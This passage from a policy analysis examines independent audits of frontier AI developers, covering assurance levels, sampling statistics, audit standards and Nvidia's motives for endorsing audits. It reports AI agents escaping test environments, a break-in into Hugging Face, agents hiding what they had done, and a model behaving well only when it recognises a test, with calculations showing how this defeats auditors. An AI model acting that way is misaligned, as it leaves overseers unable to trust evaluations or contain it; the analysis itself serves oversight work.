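The published results may also be unrepresentative. The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.75, below the 0.8 that American employers often treat as a warning sign. Nearly all the audits Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. Employers with worse results may have stopped using the tool, which would be a success for the law, or decided they didn't have to publish.

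The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's own auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The audits may have been competent, but companies could easily ignore a requirement that the city barely enforced.

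The EU's Digital Services Act leaves less room to avoid an audit. The European Commission decides which online platforms and search engines must be audited, using a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. The first 19 services were due for audits in 2024. Each platform pays its own auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can't have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months and can't audit it for more than ten years in a row.

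In these audits, the auditor grades each legal duty separately as positive, positive with comments or negative, so a single compliance rate would not be very informative. Critics mainly fault the audits for loosely specified criteria and tests. Some duties are easy to check, such as keeping a public archive of advertisements. Others require a platform to reduce risks to public debate or to children's wellbeing, and an auditor can't easily judge how much reduction is enough. An auditor of a frontier developer would have the same trouble with a duty to keep catastrophic risk low.

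The Commission can also investigate on its own. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. New York's employers had much less reason to fear that anyone would check. The Illinois law on frontier developers has a fairly clear threshold, like the EU's, but its small fines and single enforcer are closer to New York's.

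### What a second auditor adds

Huang proposed having several auditors to address the risk that someone might influence one of them. Several auditors can also catch many more flaws than one. Suppose a company has 100 serious flaws and each auditor catches 60% of them. If two auditors work independently, the second should catch 60% of the 40 flaws that the first missed, or 24, bringing the total to 84. A third would bring it to about 94.

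The result is much worse if both auditors lack the same evidence. Suppose a third of the flaws show up only in records that the company withholds from everyone. Each auditor still catches 60 flaws, which is now 90% of the roughly 67 that anyone could find. The second auditor catches 90% of the seven or so that the first missed, for a total of 66. Even a hundred auditors couldn't find more than 67. One auditor who received the missing records and examined them equally well would catch 90, so giving one auditor better access would help more than adding a second with the same restrictions.

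Two audit teams with full access can still miss the same problems, because they may use the same AI model to read the logs, have learned their methods from the same papers or consider the same kinds of harm unlikely. A developer that wanted the full benefit of a second opinion would choose auditors likely to disagree with each other, perhaps METR and a security firm with no connection to the AI safety movement.

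It also matters whether every auditor has to report. Suppose a company has one serious flaw and each of three independent auditors has a 60% chance of catching it. If all three must publish, the chance that they all miss it is only about 6%. But if the company can try one auditor after another and publish the first favourable report, it has a 78% chance of getting one, compared with 40% if there were only one auditor. Several auditors would make the public safer only if the company couldn't choose which of their reports to use.

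## The assurance standards audits would need

Google and Meta could both announce in the new year that an independent auditor is examining their AI controls. Readers couldn't tell from those announcements whether the two auditors were doing the same job. They might never learn whether either auditor had finished, because the companies gave the White House a date for hiring auditors but, as Stan noted, no date for completing an audit.

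"Audited" means little unless readers know what criteria and procedure the auditor used and how much confidence the auditor claims. Suppose two auditors examine the same alarm, which should alert staff when an AI agent leaves its test environment. One checks that there is a written procedure for answering the alarm, reads it and approves. The other requires the alarm to reach someone within an hour, sets it off 20 times at odd hours, and finds that it takes longer than that six times. Both auditors completed the checks they planned, so the company could truthfully call its alarm audited in either case.

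### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants express how confident they are using two levels of assurance set out in ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work on subjects other than past financial accounts, such as a company's emissions or its security controls. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and states the conclusion positively, as in "in our opinion, the company met the requirement." For limited assurance, the auditor does less, often mainly questioning staff and checking that their answers are plausible, and states the conclusion negatively, as in "nothing came to our attention to suggest that the company had failed to meet the requirement."

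Readers can easily read too much into the negative version, because an auditor who looks less may find less. ISAE 3000 therefore requires the auditor to summarise the work and to warn readers that it was less extensive than work for reasonable assurance. Reasonable assurance isn't a guarantee either, and doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. In the audits that PCAOB inspectors find deficient, the auditors claimed reasonable assurance without enough evidence.

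Under ISAE 3000, an accountant also can't accept the work unless suitable criteria exist, which must be relevant, complete and neutral, among other things. An accounting firm that one of the Accord's signatories hires in December could have trouble meeting this requirement, because the companies' minimum standards for their controls aren't due until a month later.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

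Brundage and colleagues adapted this idea to frontier developers. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how long the auditor stays, what they can see and what they have to take on trust. The cost estimates are very uncertain, and for the dates of the top two levels, Brundage and colleagues assumed that large investments would begin soon after January 2026.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | Estimated cost | When it might be feasible |
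|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from the outside; a little internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Already in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Parts of the inner workings of one or more systems; unredacted safety documents; samples of logs; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
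| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, including safety-related messages between staff | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and checks on the chips themselves | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1 the auditor mostly takes the company's word. The audit team tests one system by sending it questions, with some of its safety filters off, and reads the documents the company provides. The team could discover that the model readily writes working attack code, or that the company has no plan for escaped agents. It would probably not notice if the company had a good plan that nobody followed, and it couldn't discover a second model that the company never mentioned. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week test found no evidence that the system can reliably help with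 new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues accept that some other professions wouldn't call this an audit.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. It repeats some of the company's own tests, compares release records with what staff say happened, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. It also verifies most or all of the company's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. These checks should expose carelessness and selective reporting, and could support a conclusion that the company followed its own rules for a particular release. But the auditor assumes that the areas it sampled are typical of the rest and that nobody is lying.

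At AAL-3, several auditors may look at anything and follow major decisions as the company makes them. They could conclude that the company had done no secret training runs above an agreed size. Someone other than the company pays for the audit, and an oversight body sees the unredacted reports. The auditors still have to assume that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one of them is honest and competent.

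At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company will cheat whenever it can. Several independently chosen teams do the work, inspectors arrive at short notice, and employees can earn rewards for revealing hidden computing power. Engineers destroy sample chips to look for tampering. AAL-4 is modeled on arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China may eventually need it to verify each other's promises about AI.

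These levels measure confidence in an audit's conclusion. An auditor could report at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a higher level doesn't mean a safer company.

The levels also show how much more Amodei asks of auditors than Huang does. A customer who wants to know whether a laboratory follows sound engineering practice, as Huang recommends, could learn a lot from an AAL-2 audit. But rivals that agreed to slow down together would need to know that none of them was hiding training runs, which requires AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues think a very suspicious party still wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. A slowdown that included China would probably need AAL-4, so the most ambitious parts of Amodei's plan depend on assurance that nobody can provide yet.

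### Progress since January 2026

When Brundage and colleagues published their proposal, they thought the best outside assessments had only just reached AAL-1. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

Since then, outsiders' access has improved more than auditing has. METR's study of how fast Anthropic was speeding up used the kind of evidence AAL-2 calls for, but it measured the pace of research rather than judging the company against criteria. METR's embedded team at Anthropic may have enough access for an AAL-2 audit, but it doesn't have enough for AAL-3 because Anthropic normally withholds the design of its models. OpenAI's four assessors have narrower tasks.

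Nobody appears to have published an audit described as AAL-2, although such audits were supposed to be feasible by the middle of the year. Price is unlikely to be the main reason, since at $1 million an AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the Illinois law could cover.

### What ISO certificates cover

Companies can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control how it develops or uses AI. The organisation must assess its risks, decide how to deal with them, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside certifier checks that it does.

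ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certifiers' competence and impartiality and for how they carry out these audits. An accreditation body can therefore check the certifier, and the certifier can check the company, without anyone outside the company testing a model.

The company must test its own systems, but it largely decides which tests to run and what result is good enough. Suppose it decides that agents may leave their test environment in no more than 0.1% of tasks. It measures a rate of 0.08%, records the result, has a manager approve it and reviews the target every year. A certifier could find all of this in order, even though at that rate, if the company ran 100,000 such tasks a month, its agents would leave the test environment about 80 times a month.

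Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Certification didn't prevent the Opus 4.6 break-in a year later, or the long delay in discovering it. The certifier may have done its job well, because a company can have an orderly process for finding mistakes and still miss one. The certificate does have some value to an auditor, since a certified company should at least have people responsible for each risk and records to examine.

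### Standards for testing models

Standards for testing the models themselves are less developed. NIST, the US standards agency, has outlined a general framework for testing AI but doesn't expect to prescribe particular methods, because they are changing quickly. It intends to pass its draft to international standards bodies, where NIST would have no more influence than a typical contributor.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives evaluators more practical advice. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The paper advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before choosing a test, and to consider whether the model saw the questions in training. It also advises them to check any marking done by software against human judgement on a representative sample. These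 steps would make test results more reliable.

But the network's guidance covers only tests that software can score. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. An auditor checking whether a company's agents stay within the environments it confines them to would need guidance on all four.

Signatories of the White House Accord have also contributed to guidance for evaluators. In May OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gave advice on assessing models' capabilities and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, earlier described how its member companies use outside assessments to confirm or supplement their own, "where appropriate". Such documents can save evaluators from negotiating every detail each time, but they are a weak basis for judging the companies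 that wrote them, particularly if those companies decide when an assessment is appropriate.

### Standards for auditors

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, covers the evaluator's working conditions. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, says it applies the standard by asking for versions of a model with and without safeguards, choosing its own methods, and telling readers which versions it could test and for how long. The developer may ask SecureBio to redact confidential business information but can't use redactions to hide bad results. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

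These are good rules that would help readers decide how far to trust an evaluation, but they don't set the result a company needs to pass. SecureBio promises them for model assessments, though its current review for Anthropic needs Anthropic's approval before publication. Readers would need to know which terms applied as well as which organisation did the work.

Governments have begun to decide who may call themselves an auditor or verifier. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues surveyed the American rules in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). California passed a law in September that lets organisations earn a state designation by demonstrating "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but no company has to hire a designated organisation. A separate California law requires AI auditors to register with the state by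 2029. Illinois requires only that auditors be competent and financially independent of the developer.

Connecticut has a pilot programme with up to five approved verifiers. Companies that pass can use the verification as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This gives them a reason to volunteer, but a poor verification could help a careless company defend itself against the people it harmed.

In June, the European AI Office was still asking experts how independent and well qualified outside evaluators under the Code of Practice should be, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

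Brundage and colleagues propose a basic credential for auditors and additional ones for specialities such as biosecurity or alignment. People without credentials could still do limited technical work under supervision. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators the way forensic laboratories test their staff, by giving them problems to solve independently. An accreditor could plant 20 flaws in a practice system and count how many each team found. This would measure skill better than a list of qualifications, and would give the public some idea of how much a typical auditor misses.

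### How much a sample can prove

Even an excellent auditor can examine only part of what a model does. Suppose an auditor gives a model 300 tasks chosen at random from its ordinary work, and it breaks no rules. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

This limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean trials. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. With few trials, the limit is very loose. If staff respond in time to all 20 of an auditor's practice alarms, they could still fail to do so for almost 14% of real ones.

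Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on the failure. It might be tolerable if the model misspelled names, but not if it broke into other companies' computers. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can use only the public version of a model may struggle to show even that the rate is this low, because limits on how fast they can send questions may prevent them from running enough trials.

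Sampling a company's logs for rare incidents has similar limits. If ten incidents are scattered through the logs and an auditor reads 5% of the records at random, the chance of missing all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of finding at least one. To raise that to 95%, the auditor would have to read about 26% of the records. If there were only one incident, the auditor would have to read 95% of them.

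The calculation assumes that the incidents are spread out. If all ten were in one file and the auditor picked 5% of the files, the chance of finding any would be 5%. The auditor also can't sample records the company doesn't know it has, and Anthropic missed a batch in its first search this summer.

Both calculations fail if a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it, because the 300 trials then don't measure how it behaves in real use. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 5% of its real tasks but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 98% of tests. It will break the rules in only 0.1% of trials, so it has about a 74% chance of passing all 300. The auditor would then report a rate below 1% when the true rate was 5%. Running more trials of the same kind could make the auditor more confident without correcting the bias. METR had this worry about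 Opus 4.6 in March.

Logs of real work should be more reliable, because the model has no test to recognise. But the same problem returns if the logs come from test runs, or if agents can work out which records an auditor will read. The 40% figure also depends on the auditor recognising any incident in the records they read, and METR has documented agents that tried to hide what they had done. If the auditor recognised only half of the incidents, the chance of finding at least one of the ten would fall from 40% to about 22%, and if the agents hid all ten well enough, the auditor could read every record and find none.

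Auditors can reduce this problem by disguising tests as ordinary work and looking inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. Brundage and colleagues propose that AAL-2 auditors examine a model's inner workings for deliberate underperformance. Until such methods are reliable, auditors who attach a 95% confidence figure to test results should state that it assumes the model behaves the same way outside the test.

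### What a useful report must state

For the claim that a company's agents connected only to approved systems, and that an alarm would have reached staff within an hour if one had tried anything else, the core of a useful report might read:

> We examined AI agents that the company ran for its own purposes between January 1 and March 31, 2027. We did not examine agents run by customers. The company had lost one week of network records from one group of machines. We searched all the other records and found no unapproved connection. In 17 of 20 unannounced drills, the alarm reached a staff member within an hour. We conclude at AAL-2 that the company met the connection requirement on the machines and dates we could check, and that it did not meet the alarm requirement. The company paid our fee and redacted one passage. The redaction does not affect these conclusions.

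The report should also explain the auditor's reasoning, recommend repairs and list the changes that would make the findings outdated. Brundage and colleagues want it to contain enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat the main steps. The public version can omit passwords and network diagrams but should keep the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions.

Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a particular version of a system, in a particular setting and for stated uses. They object to applying findings to a developer or a family of models as a whole. This seems to conflict with Brundage and colleagues, who want to audit whole companies. The positions are compatible if an auditor examines the whole company but states exactly which systems each finding covers. A single grade for the company, which many customers and investors would probably prefer, would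 be harder to justify.

Audit standards need a separate category for missing evidence. Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator conclude that there was not enough evidence to decide, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding records. They cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside developer for data about its own automated system. The state's auditors received late and incomplete data, which delayed their work. This category needn't conflict with Brundage and colleagues' harsher rule for unjustified refusals, if evaluators use it only for records that never existed or that the company lost by accident.

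Readers also need to know which tests the auditor planned in advance. An auditor who tries 50 tests and reports the three most striking can make almost any company look good or bad. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record the question, methods and necessary evidence before they begin, explain any later changes, and report exploratory work separately. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry ministry, ISED, asks evaluators to explain why they developed a test and which contexts its results apply to. A test of whether a model can write attack code, for example, doesn't show whether it would attack anyone unprompted.

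The company should have a chance to correct errors before publication, and readers should be able to see what it disputed. Kalkar and colleagues would have the evaluator retest after any repair, including for new faults the repair might have caused, and keep unresolved problems in the record.

### Box-ticking

More detailed standards make audits easier to compare, but they also give companies a target other than safety. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to improve their score. If auditors check whether an alarm reaches a staff member within an hour, a company could meet the requirement by sending every alarm to an employee who acknowledges it without reading it, which would do nothing to contain an escaped agent.

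Automated tests can have the same effect on auditors. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators may choose to measure whatever software can easily score. Counting correct answers to multiple-choice questions about computer security is much easier than finding out whether night-shift staff take alarms seriously.

Standards can become outdated as easily as laws, so Brundage and colleagues recommend keeping the goals fixed and letting the methods change. For the alarm, the goal would be for staff to stop an escaped agent before it does harm. Auditors could start with a one-hour limit and shorten it as agents get faster, or replace the drill once companies learn to prepare for it.

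Keeping some tests secret also helps. SecureBio withholds one set of tasks from all outsiders and compares models' scores on those with their scores on its other tasks. A model that does much better on the tasks outsiders have seen may have trained on them. SecureBio also gives developers only overall scores, which makes it harder for them to train a model to pass particular questions. But outsiders can't check whether the secret tasks are any good, so another evaluator or an overseer would need to see them.

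Auditors themselves can do only what a checklist requires, especially if they compete on price. Brundage and colleagues want independent watchdogs to grade published audits on whether they contain enough detail for others to repeat them and whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Agreement between auditors helps catch careless work, but auditors who all follow the same poor checklist will also agree. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let auditors change the scope when they find something unexpected and spend part of their time attacking systems without a fixed plan. This would make results harder to compare between companies, but give auditors a better chance of finding a danger that nobody anticipated.

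## Why Nvidia endorsed audits

Audits of frontier developers would mainly affect companies that buy Nvidia's chips. Suppliers don't usually ask for closer inspection of their best customers, so readers may wonder what Nvidia gains by endorsing audits. The public record covers its products, its lobbying and Huang's statements, but not his motives, and he probably had more than one.

### Public trust

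Huang's own explanation is that people won't fully adopt AI until they trust it. Two weeks after endorsing auditors, he wrote on X that AI's promise "can only be realized when people have confidence" in how companies build and use it, according to Townhall. "Safety is how trust is earned," he added. He was introducing Nvidia's new system for controlling AI agents, but the same reasoning applies to audits. At the All-In Summit, he had said of the AI companies that "we ought to hold them to extraordinary standards," ANI reported.

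NVIDIA (2026) supported the idea with a short history of the web. In the 1990s, a web page could infect a visitor's computer. Browsers then began to isolate each page in its own sandbox, encryption protected the connection, and online commerce became possible. Nvidia argued that security helped the industry grow faster, and that the internet had not become secure "by requiring that web developers promise to be good". This is a good argument for outside checks, but it fits awkwardly with the page of voluntary promises that Huang signed the next day.

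Nvidia also stands to make a great deal of money if the public trusts AI. Boak (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* that plans for new data centres were already meeting objections in June. According to Dina, Huang told Klein that alarmism was reducing local support for the industry. Huang also said that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion to build, according to 董. A single blocked project can therefore cost its suppliers billions in sales. Nvidia could still sincerely want the public to trust AI while profiting from that trust.

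A better reason for doubt is that Huang has not called for auditors to publish their findings, and an audit that only the board reads can't do much for public confidence. He may not have thought about it, but someone who mainly wanted to win the public's trust would probably call for publication first.

### Demand for chips

The most obvious commercial explanation is that audits don't reduce demand for chips, whereas a slowdown could. A developer can pass an audit and keep buying as many chips as it likes. But if an agreement to slow down meant that a developer built a new computing cluster for its next generation of models every 18 months instead of every year, it would build two clusters every three years instead of three, and its suppliers would lose a third of those orders. A legal limit on computing power would affect sales even more directly.

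The loss might be smaller than this suggests. Companies also need chips to run finished models for their customers, and Amodei wants to use the extra time for safety research, which needs chips. Huang doesn't expect supply to overtake demand for at least two or three years, according to 董. If he is right, other buyers might buy the chips that a slower laboratory didn't need. But Nvidia was worth roughly $5 trillion in June, and a slowdown could make investors doubt its growth well before sales fell.

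Testing also uses chips, and Huang has predicted that the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold. Outside audits would account for very little of that growth. Huang told Klein that a gigawatt data centre can earn $40 billion to $50 billion a year in rent. At that rate, the $1 million that an AAL-2 audit might cost would rent one for about 12 minutes. Developers' own tests use far more computing power, but even a tenfold increase is small compared with Huang's forecast that computing demand could grow a billionfold. Extra sales from testing probably matter much less to Nvidia than avoiding a slowdown.

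Audits also place responsibility on the developer. Liability law does too, and Huang thinks AI companies should get no relief from it. Officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have said that some companies asked for such relief, but didn't name them, according to CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast*. If a developer has to let in auditors and pay for the harm it causes, lawmakers may see less need to regulate the company that sold it the chips. This is an inference about Nvidia's interests, though, and the company accepts that hardware providers share some responsibility for keeping agents safe.

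### The agent-safety platform

Nvidia launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on September 28, the day before the Accord. One part, OpenShell, is software that confines an AI agent to a sandbox, where it can reach files, tools and websites only with permission. The other, Sentry, monitors the agent from a separate Nvidia chip, the BlueField-4, in case the agent gets past OpenShell. The chip sits on the agent's only path to the model, and Nvidia says Sentry can cut the agent off within milliseconds if it tries to leave its sandbox.

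OpenShell is free, has a permissive licence and runs on other companies' processors, so Nvidia did not endorse audits to sell safety software. But Sentry is available only on Nvidia's own servers for now, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*, so Nvidia would make its money on the hardware.

Strict audits could help sell that hardware. An auditor checking whether agents had stayed within their limits would want records the agents couldn't alter, and Nvidia says Sentry provides them. If an audit standard required monitoring on a separate chip, developers would have a reason to buy Nvidia's. A better standard would state what the monitoring must achieve and let AMD or Intel meet that requirement in another way.

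Nvidia will have some influence over this, since the Accord's signatories are supposed to develop standards together. But Google, Meta and OpenAI are also involved, and none of them is among the platform's more than 100 partners. HotHardware attributed their absence to competition with Nvidia in AI chips. The three companies would be unlikely to accept a standard that only Nvidia's hardware could meet.

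Nvidia probably couldn't have recruited 100 partners in two weeks, so Huang presumably knew about the platform when he endorsed auditors on September 14. So he had a commercial interest, but that doesn't show it was why he endorsed them. The platform also can't replace an auditor, because the company running it decides what its agents may do. Someone else still has to check whether those permissions are too broad and whether anyone responds to the alarms.

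### Hugging Face and open-weight models

On September 3, eleven days before Huang spoke at the summit, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Tech.eu (2026) reported that the deal should close in the first half of 2027, though Tom's Hardware and others have described Hugging Face as already belonging to Nvidia. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*), so a law that made it harder to publish models could seriously harm it. Hale (2026), in *'The planets aligned'*, reported that Nvidia warned investors in a securities filing that government restrictions might hurt both its own business and Hugging Face. That filing makes this interest among the best documented of Nvidia's interests in the debate.

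Nvidia publishes its own open-weight models. According to Tom's Hardware, Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, has 550 billion parameters and scored 47.7 on an index of general capability, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 53.9. In July, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter defending open weights while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models. Huang, who helped write the letter, argued that open weights let people inspect a model, adapt it and run it on their own data, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* that Huang also called Chinese models such as Kimi "excellent" and wanted Americans to embrace them.

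Open models are good for the chip business. A company that downloads a model needs chips to run it, and thousands of such customers would make Nvidia less dependent on a few giant developers, some of which now compete with it in chips. Huang promised that Hugging Face users would not need Nvidia's hardware, but many would presumably choose it.

Requiring a licence to publish models would threaten this business more than the Accord's audits do, since the auditors can't block a release. But Nvidia has an interest in keeping any strict test of removable safeguards out of the audit standards.

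In July, Nvidia argued in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* that safety depends on everything around a model, including permissions, logs and evaluation, not just on whether its weights are open. The Hugging Face break-in supports this, since OpenAI hadn't published the weights of the research prototype involved and its agents escaped anyway. But a criminal who downloads an open model can leave out the permissions and logs. Leading Chinese models are available to download from Hugging Face, and anyone who rents enough computing power can already run them without their safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps*.

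The purchase also gives Nvidia a reason to want thorough audits. Another developer's agents have broken into the company it is buying, and Nvidia would bear much of the cost of a second attack once the deal closes.

### Relations with the White House

Private audits suit an administration that wants the industry to police itself, and Nvidia has strong reasons to stay on good terms with that administration, since the Commerce Department can block its exports. Boak reported that Huang said Trump "calls me in the middle of the night", and that Air Force One picked Huang up in Alaska on the way to Trump's state visit to China. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said at the December hearing that Huang had donated $1 million to Trump's inauguration and another million to dine with him. She also said Nvidia had pledged $25 million for Trump's ballroom (Hendrix,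 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Politics may explain why Huang prefers private, voluntary audits, but it explains less well why he wanted auditors at all. If he had only wanted to please Trump, he could have just agreed that the alarm was a hoax. He endorsed auditors two weeks before the Accord and then helped recruit companies for it, so he may have influenced the administration as much as it influenced him.

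His position has been useful to opponents of regulation. Townhall, a conservative site, praised Nvidia's safety platform as a reminder that AI safety need not mean "a sprawling federal bureaucracy". It argued that companies with customers and billions of dollars to lose don't need Washington to tell them that unsafe products are bad for business.

### What audits would cost Nvidia

The Accord requires Nvidia to hire an auditor, who might find weaknesses in how Nvidia tests its own models. That would embarrass the company, because its chief executive tells the laboratories to test more. The auditor will have recent work to examine, since Nvidia launched its Nemotron 4 models the week Huang testified.

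An audit would burden Nvidia, but only slightly. A $1 million fee is negligible for the company, and the audit would cover its AI models, which are a sideline to its chip business. If the auditor's findings delayed a Nemotron model by three months, Nvidia would keep selling chips, whereas the same delay to a flagship model could hurt OpenAI or Anthropic badly. Agreeing to an audit is therefore weaker evidence of conviction from Huang than from Amodei.

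AMD also sells AI chips and would also gain if audits replaced a slowdown. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, attended the White House event but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times. The report gave no reason. If chip sales alone explained Huang's signature, one might have expected Su to sign too. Perhaps Nvidia signed because of interests that AMD doesn't share, such as Hugging Face.

Another possible reason AMD didn't sign is that the Accord is for companies that develop and deploy frontier models, and AMD is mainly a chip maker. Microsoft didn't sign either, though its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had backed Amodei's call to slow down. So the lack of a signature is weak evidence of what a company thinks of audits.

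### Nvidia's policy record

Nvidia has supported voluntary safety commitments under presidents of both parties. In September 2023 it joined the Biden administration's commitments, which included testing products before release and protecting models against cyberattacks and insiders, according to Finkle's *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington's Efforts to Ensure AI Safety*. The same day, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, suggested to senators that regulators had a natural role in ensuring that exceptionally large new models were accurate and safe. Nvidia's support for safety checks therefore predates its friendship with Trump and its quarrel with Amodei, though Dally gave the government a larger role in them than Huang does now.

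Nvidia has been much less willing to accept binding rules that could limit its sales. Huang met Trump and Republican senators on December 3, 2025 (Fortune, 2025). He opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips abroad, and lawmakers dropped it from the annual defence bill. He also warned that state-by-state regulation "would drag this industry into a halt", according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. That objection would now apply to Illinois's audit requirement, the only American law that requires audits of frontier developers, but Illinois passed it seven months later, so he wasn't arguing against audits.

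In June 2026 he said that AI needed some government regulation and safety standards, Boak reported. In September he told Klein that he would "absolutely add more regulation" for self-driving cars if something was missing, according to CNA. Nvidia develops models for such cars, so those rules could cost his own company money.

In July Huang told Axios that some companies hoped the government would create regulations "to their advantage". He didn't name the companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic, both major Nvidia customers, had been urging Washington to take the risks of advanced AI seriously. Nvidia is open to the same suspicion, because it would benefit from a system of audits that left chip sales and open-weight models alone.

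### Checks on where chips are

The US government also wants to check where advanced chips are, mainly to keep them out of China. These checks serve a different purpose from audits of AI developers. A chip can be where its export licence allows and still be running agents that nobody is monitoring, and an audit of OpenAI's controls would not detect chips smuggled to Shanghai.

Nvidia has moved towards supporting location checks while under pressure from Congress. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to verify their chips' locations through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called these measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him "of course we can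 do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when asked to confirm his account.

On November 30, the day before lawmakers first questioned Huang, Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies specialising in AI would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool verifies which chips a customer has and where they are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that Nvidia also backed a law to support the government's new rules on renting chips remotely.

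Nvidia also signalled that it might support limits on exports to American adversaries, which The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* called a "notable shift". The shift put fairly little money at risk, because Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was near zero by its own account in August. Limits on sales to Southeast Asia could cost it much more.

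Lawmakers from both parties were threatening stricter rules when Nvidia made these changes. At the hearing, Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, asked whether anyone could trust companies with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Similar pressure might persuade Nvidia to accept mandatory audits.

Fleet Intelligence also shows that Nvidia can attach conditions to the use of its chips. In principle, it could refuse to sell its newest chips to any frontier developer that has no outside auditor. That would give some force to Huang's remark about never supplying systems that people had not helped to evaluate. But competition law might prevent this, and a developer could buy from AMD or design its own chips.

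### What the endorsement changes

Huang's endorsement makes it easier for politicians who oppose a slowdown to support outside auditors. Most advocates of audits have little influence with the Trump administration, but Axios described Huang as influential there. Few other people could have helped bring Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic together behind the same commitments.

But the endorsement could make compulsory audits less likely. Opponents of a law requiring them can now say that the industry already has auditors, even if those auditors report only to the companies' boards. Supporters of such a law can't fairly count Huang as an ally, since he hasn't backed one.

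Huang is right that a developer's alarms need outside testing, regardless of Nvidia's commercial interests. Those interests matter more when he helps decide what the auditors examine, because he could support strict checks on containment while opposing any that might delay a large chip order or restrict open-weight models.

### Future conduct that would tell the explanations apart

Several decisions that Nvidia may soon face would give better evidence of its motives than further interviews could.

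| Decision | If Nvidia mainly wants public trust | If Nvidia mainly wants to protect its sales |
|---|---|---|
| Its own audit | Publishes the findings, including failures | Announces only that an audit took place |
| A bill requiring audits | Supports it, even alongside stricter state laws | Supports it only in place of licensing and state laws, or not at all |
| Standards for monitoring agents | Accepts any hardware that does the job | Favours features of its own chips |
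| A customer whose auditor finds that it can't contain its agents | Backs a halt until the customer fixes the problem | Asks for better engineering while the work continues |

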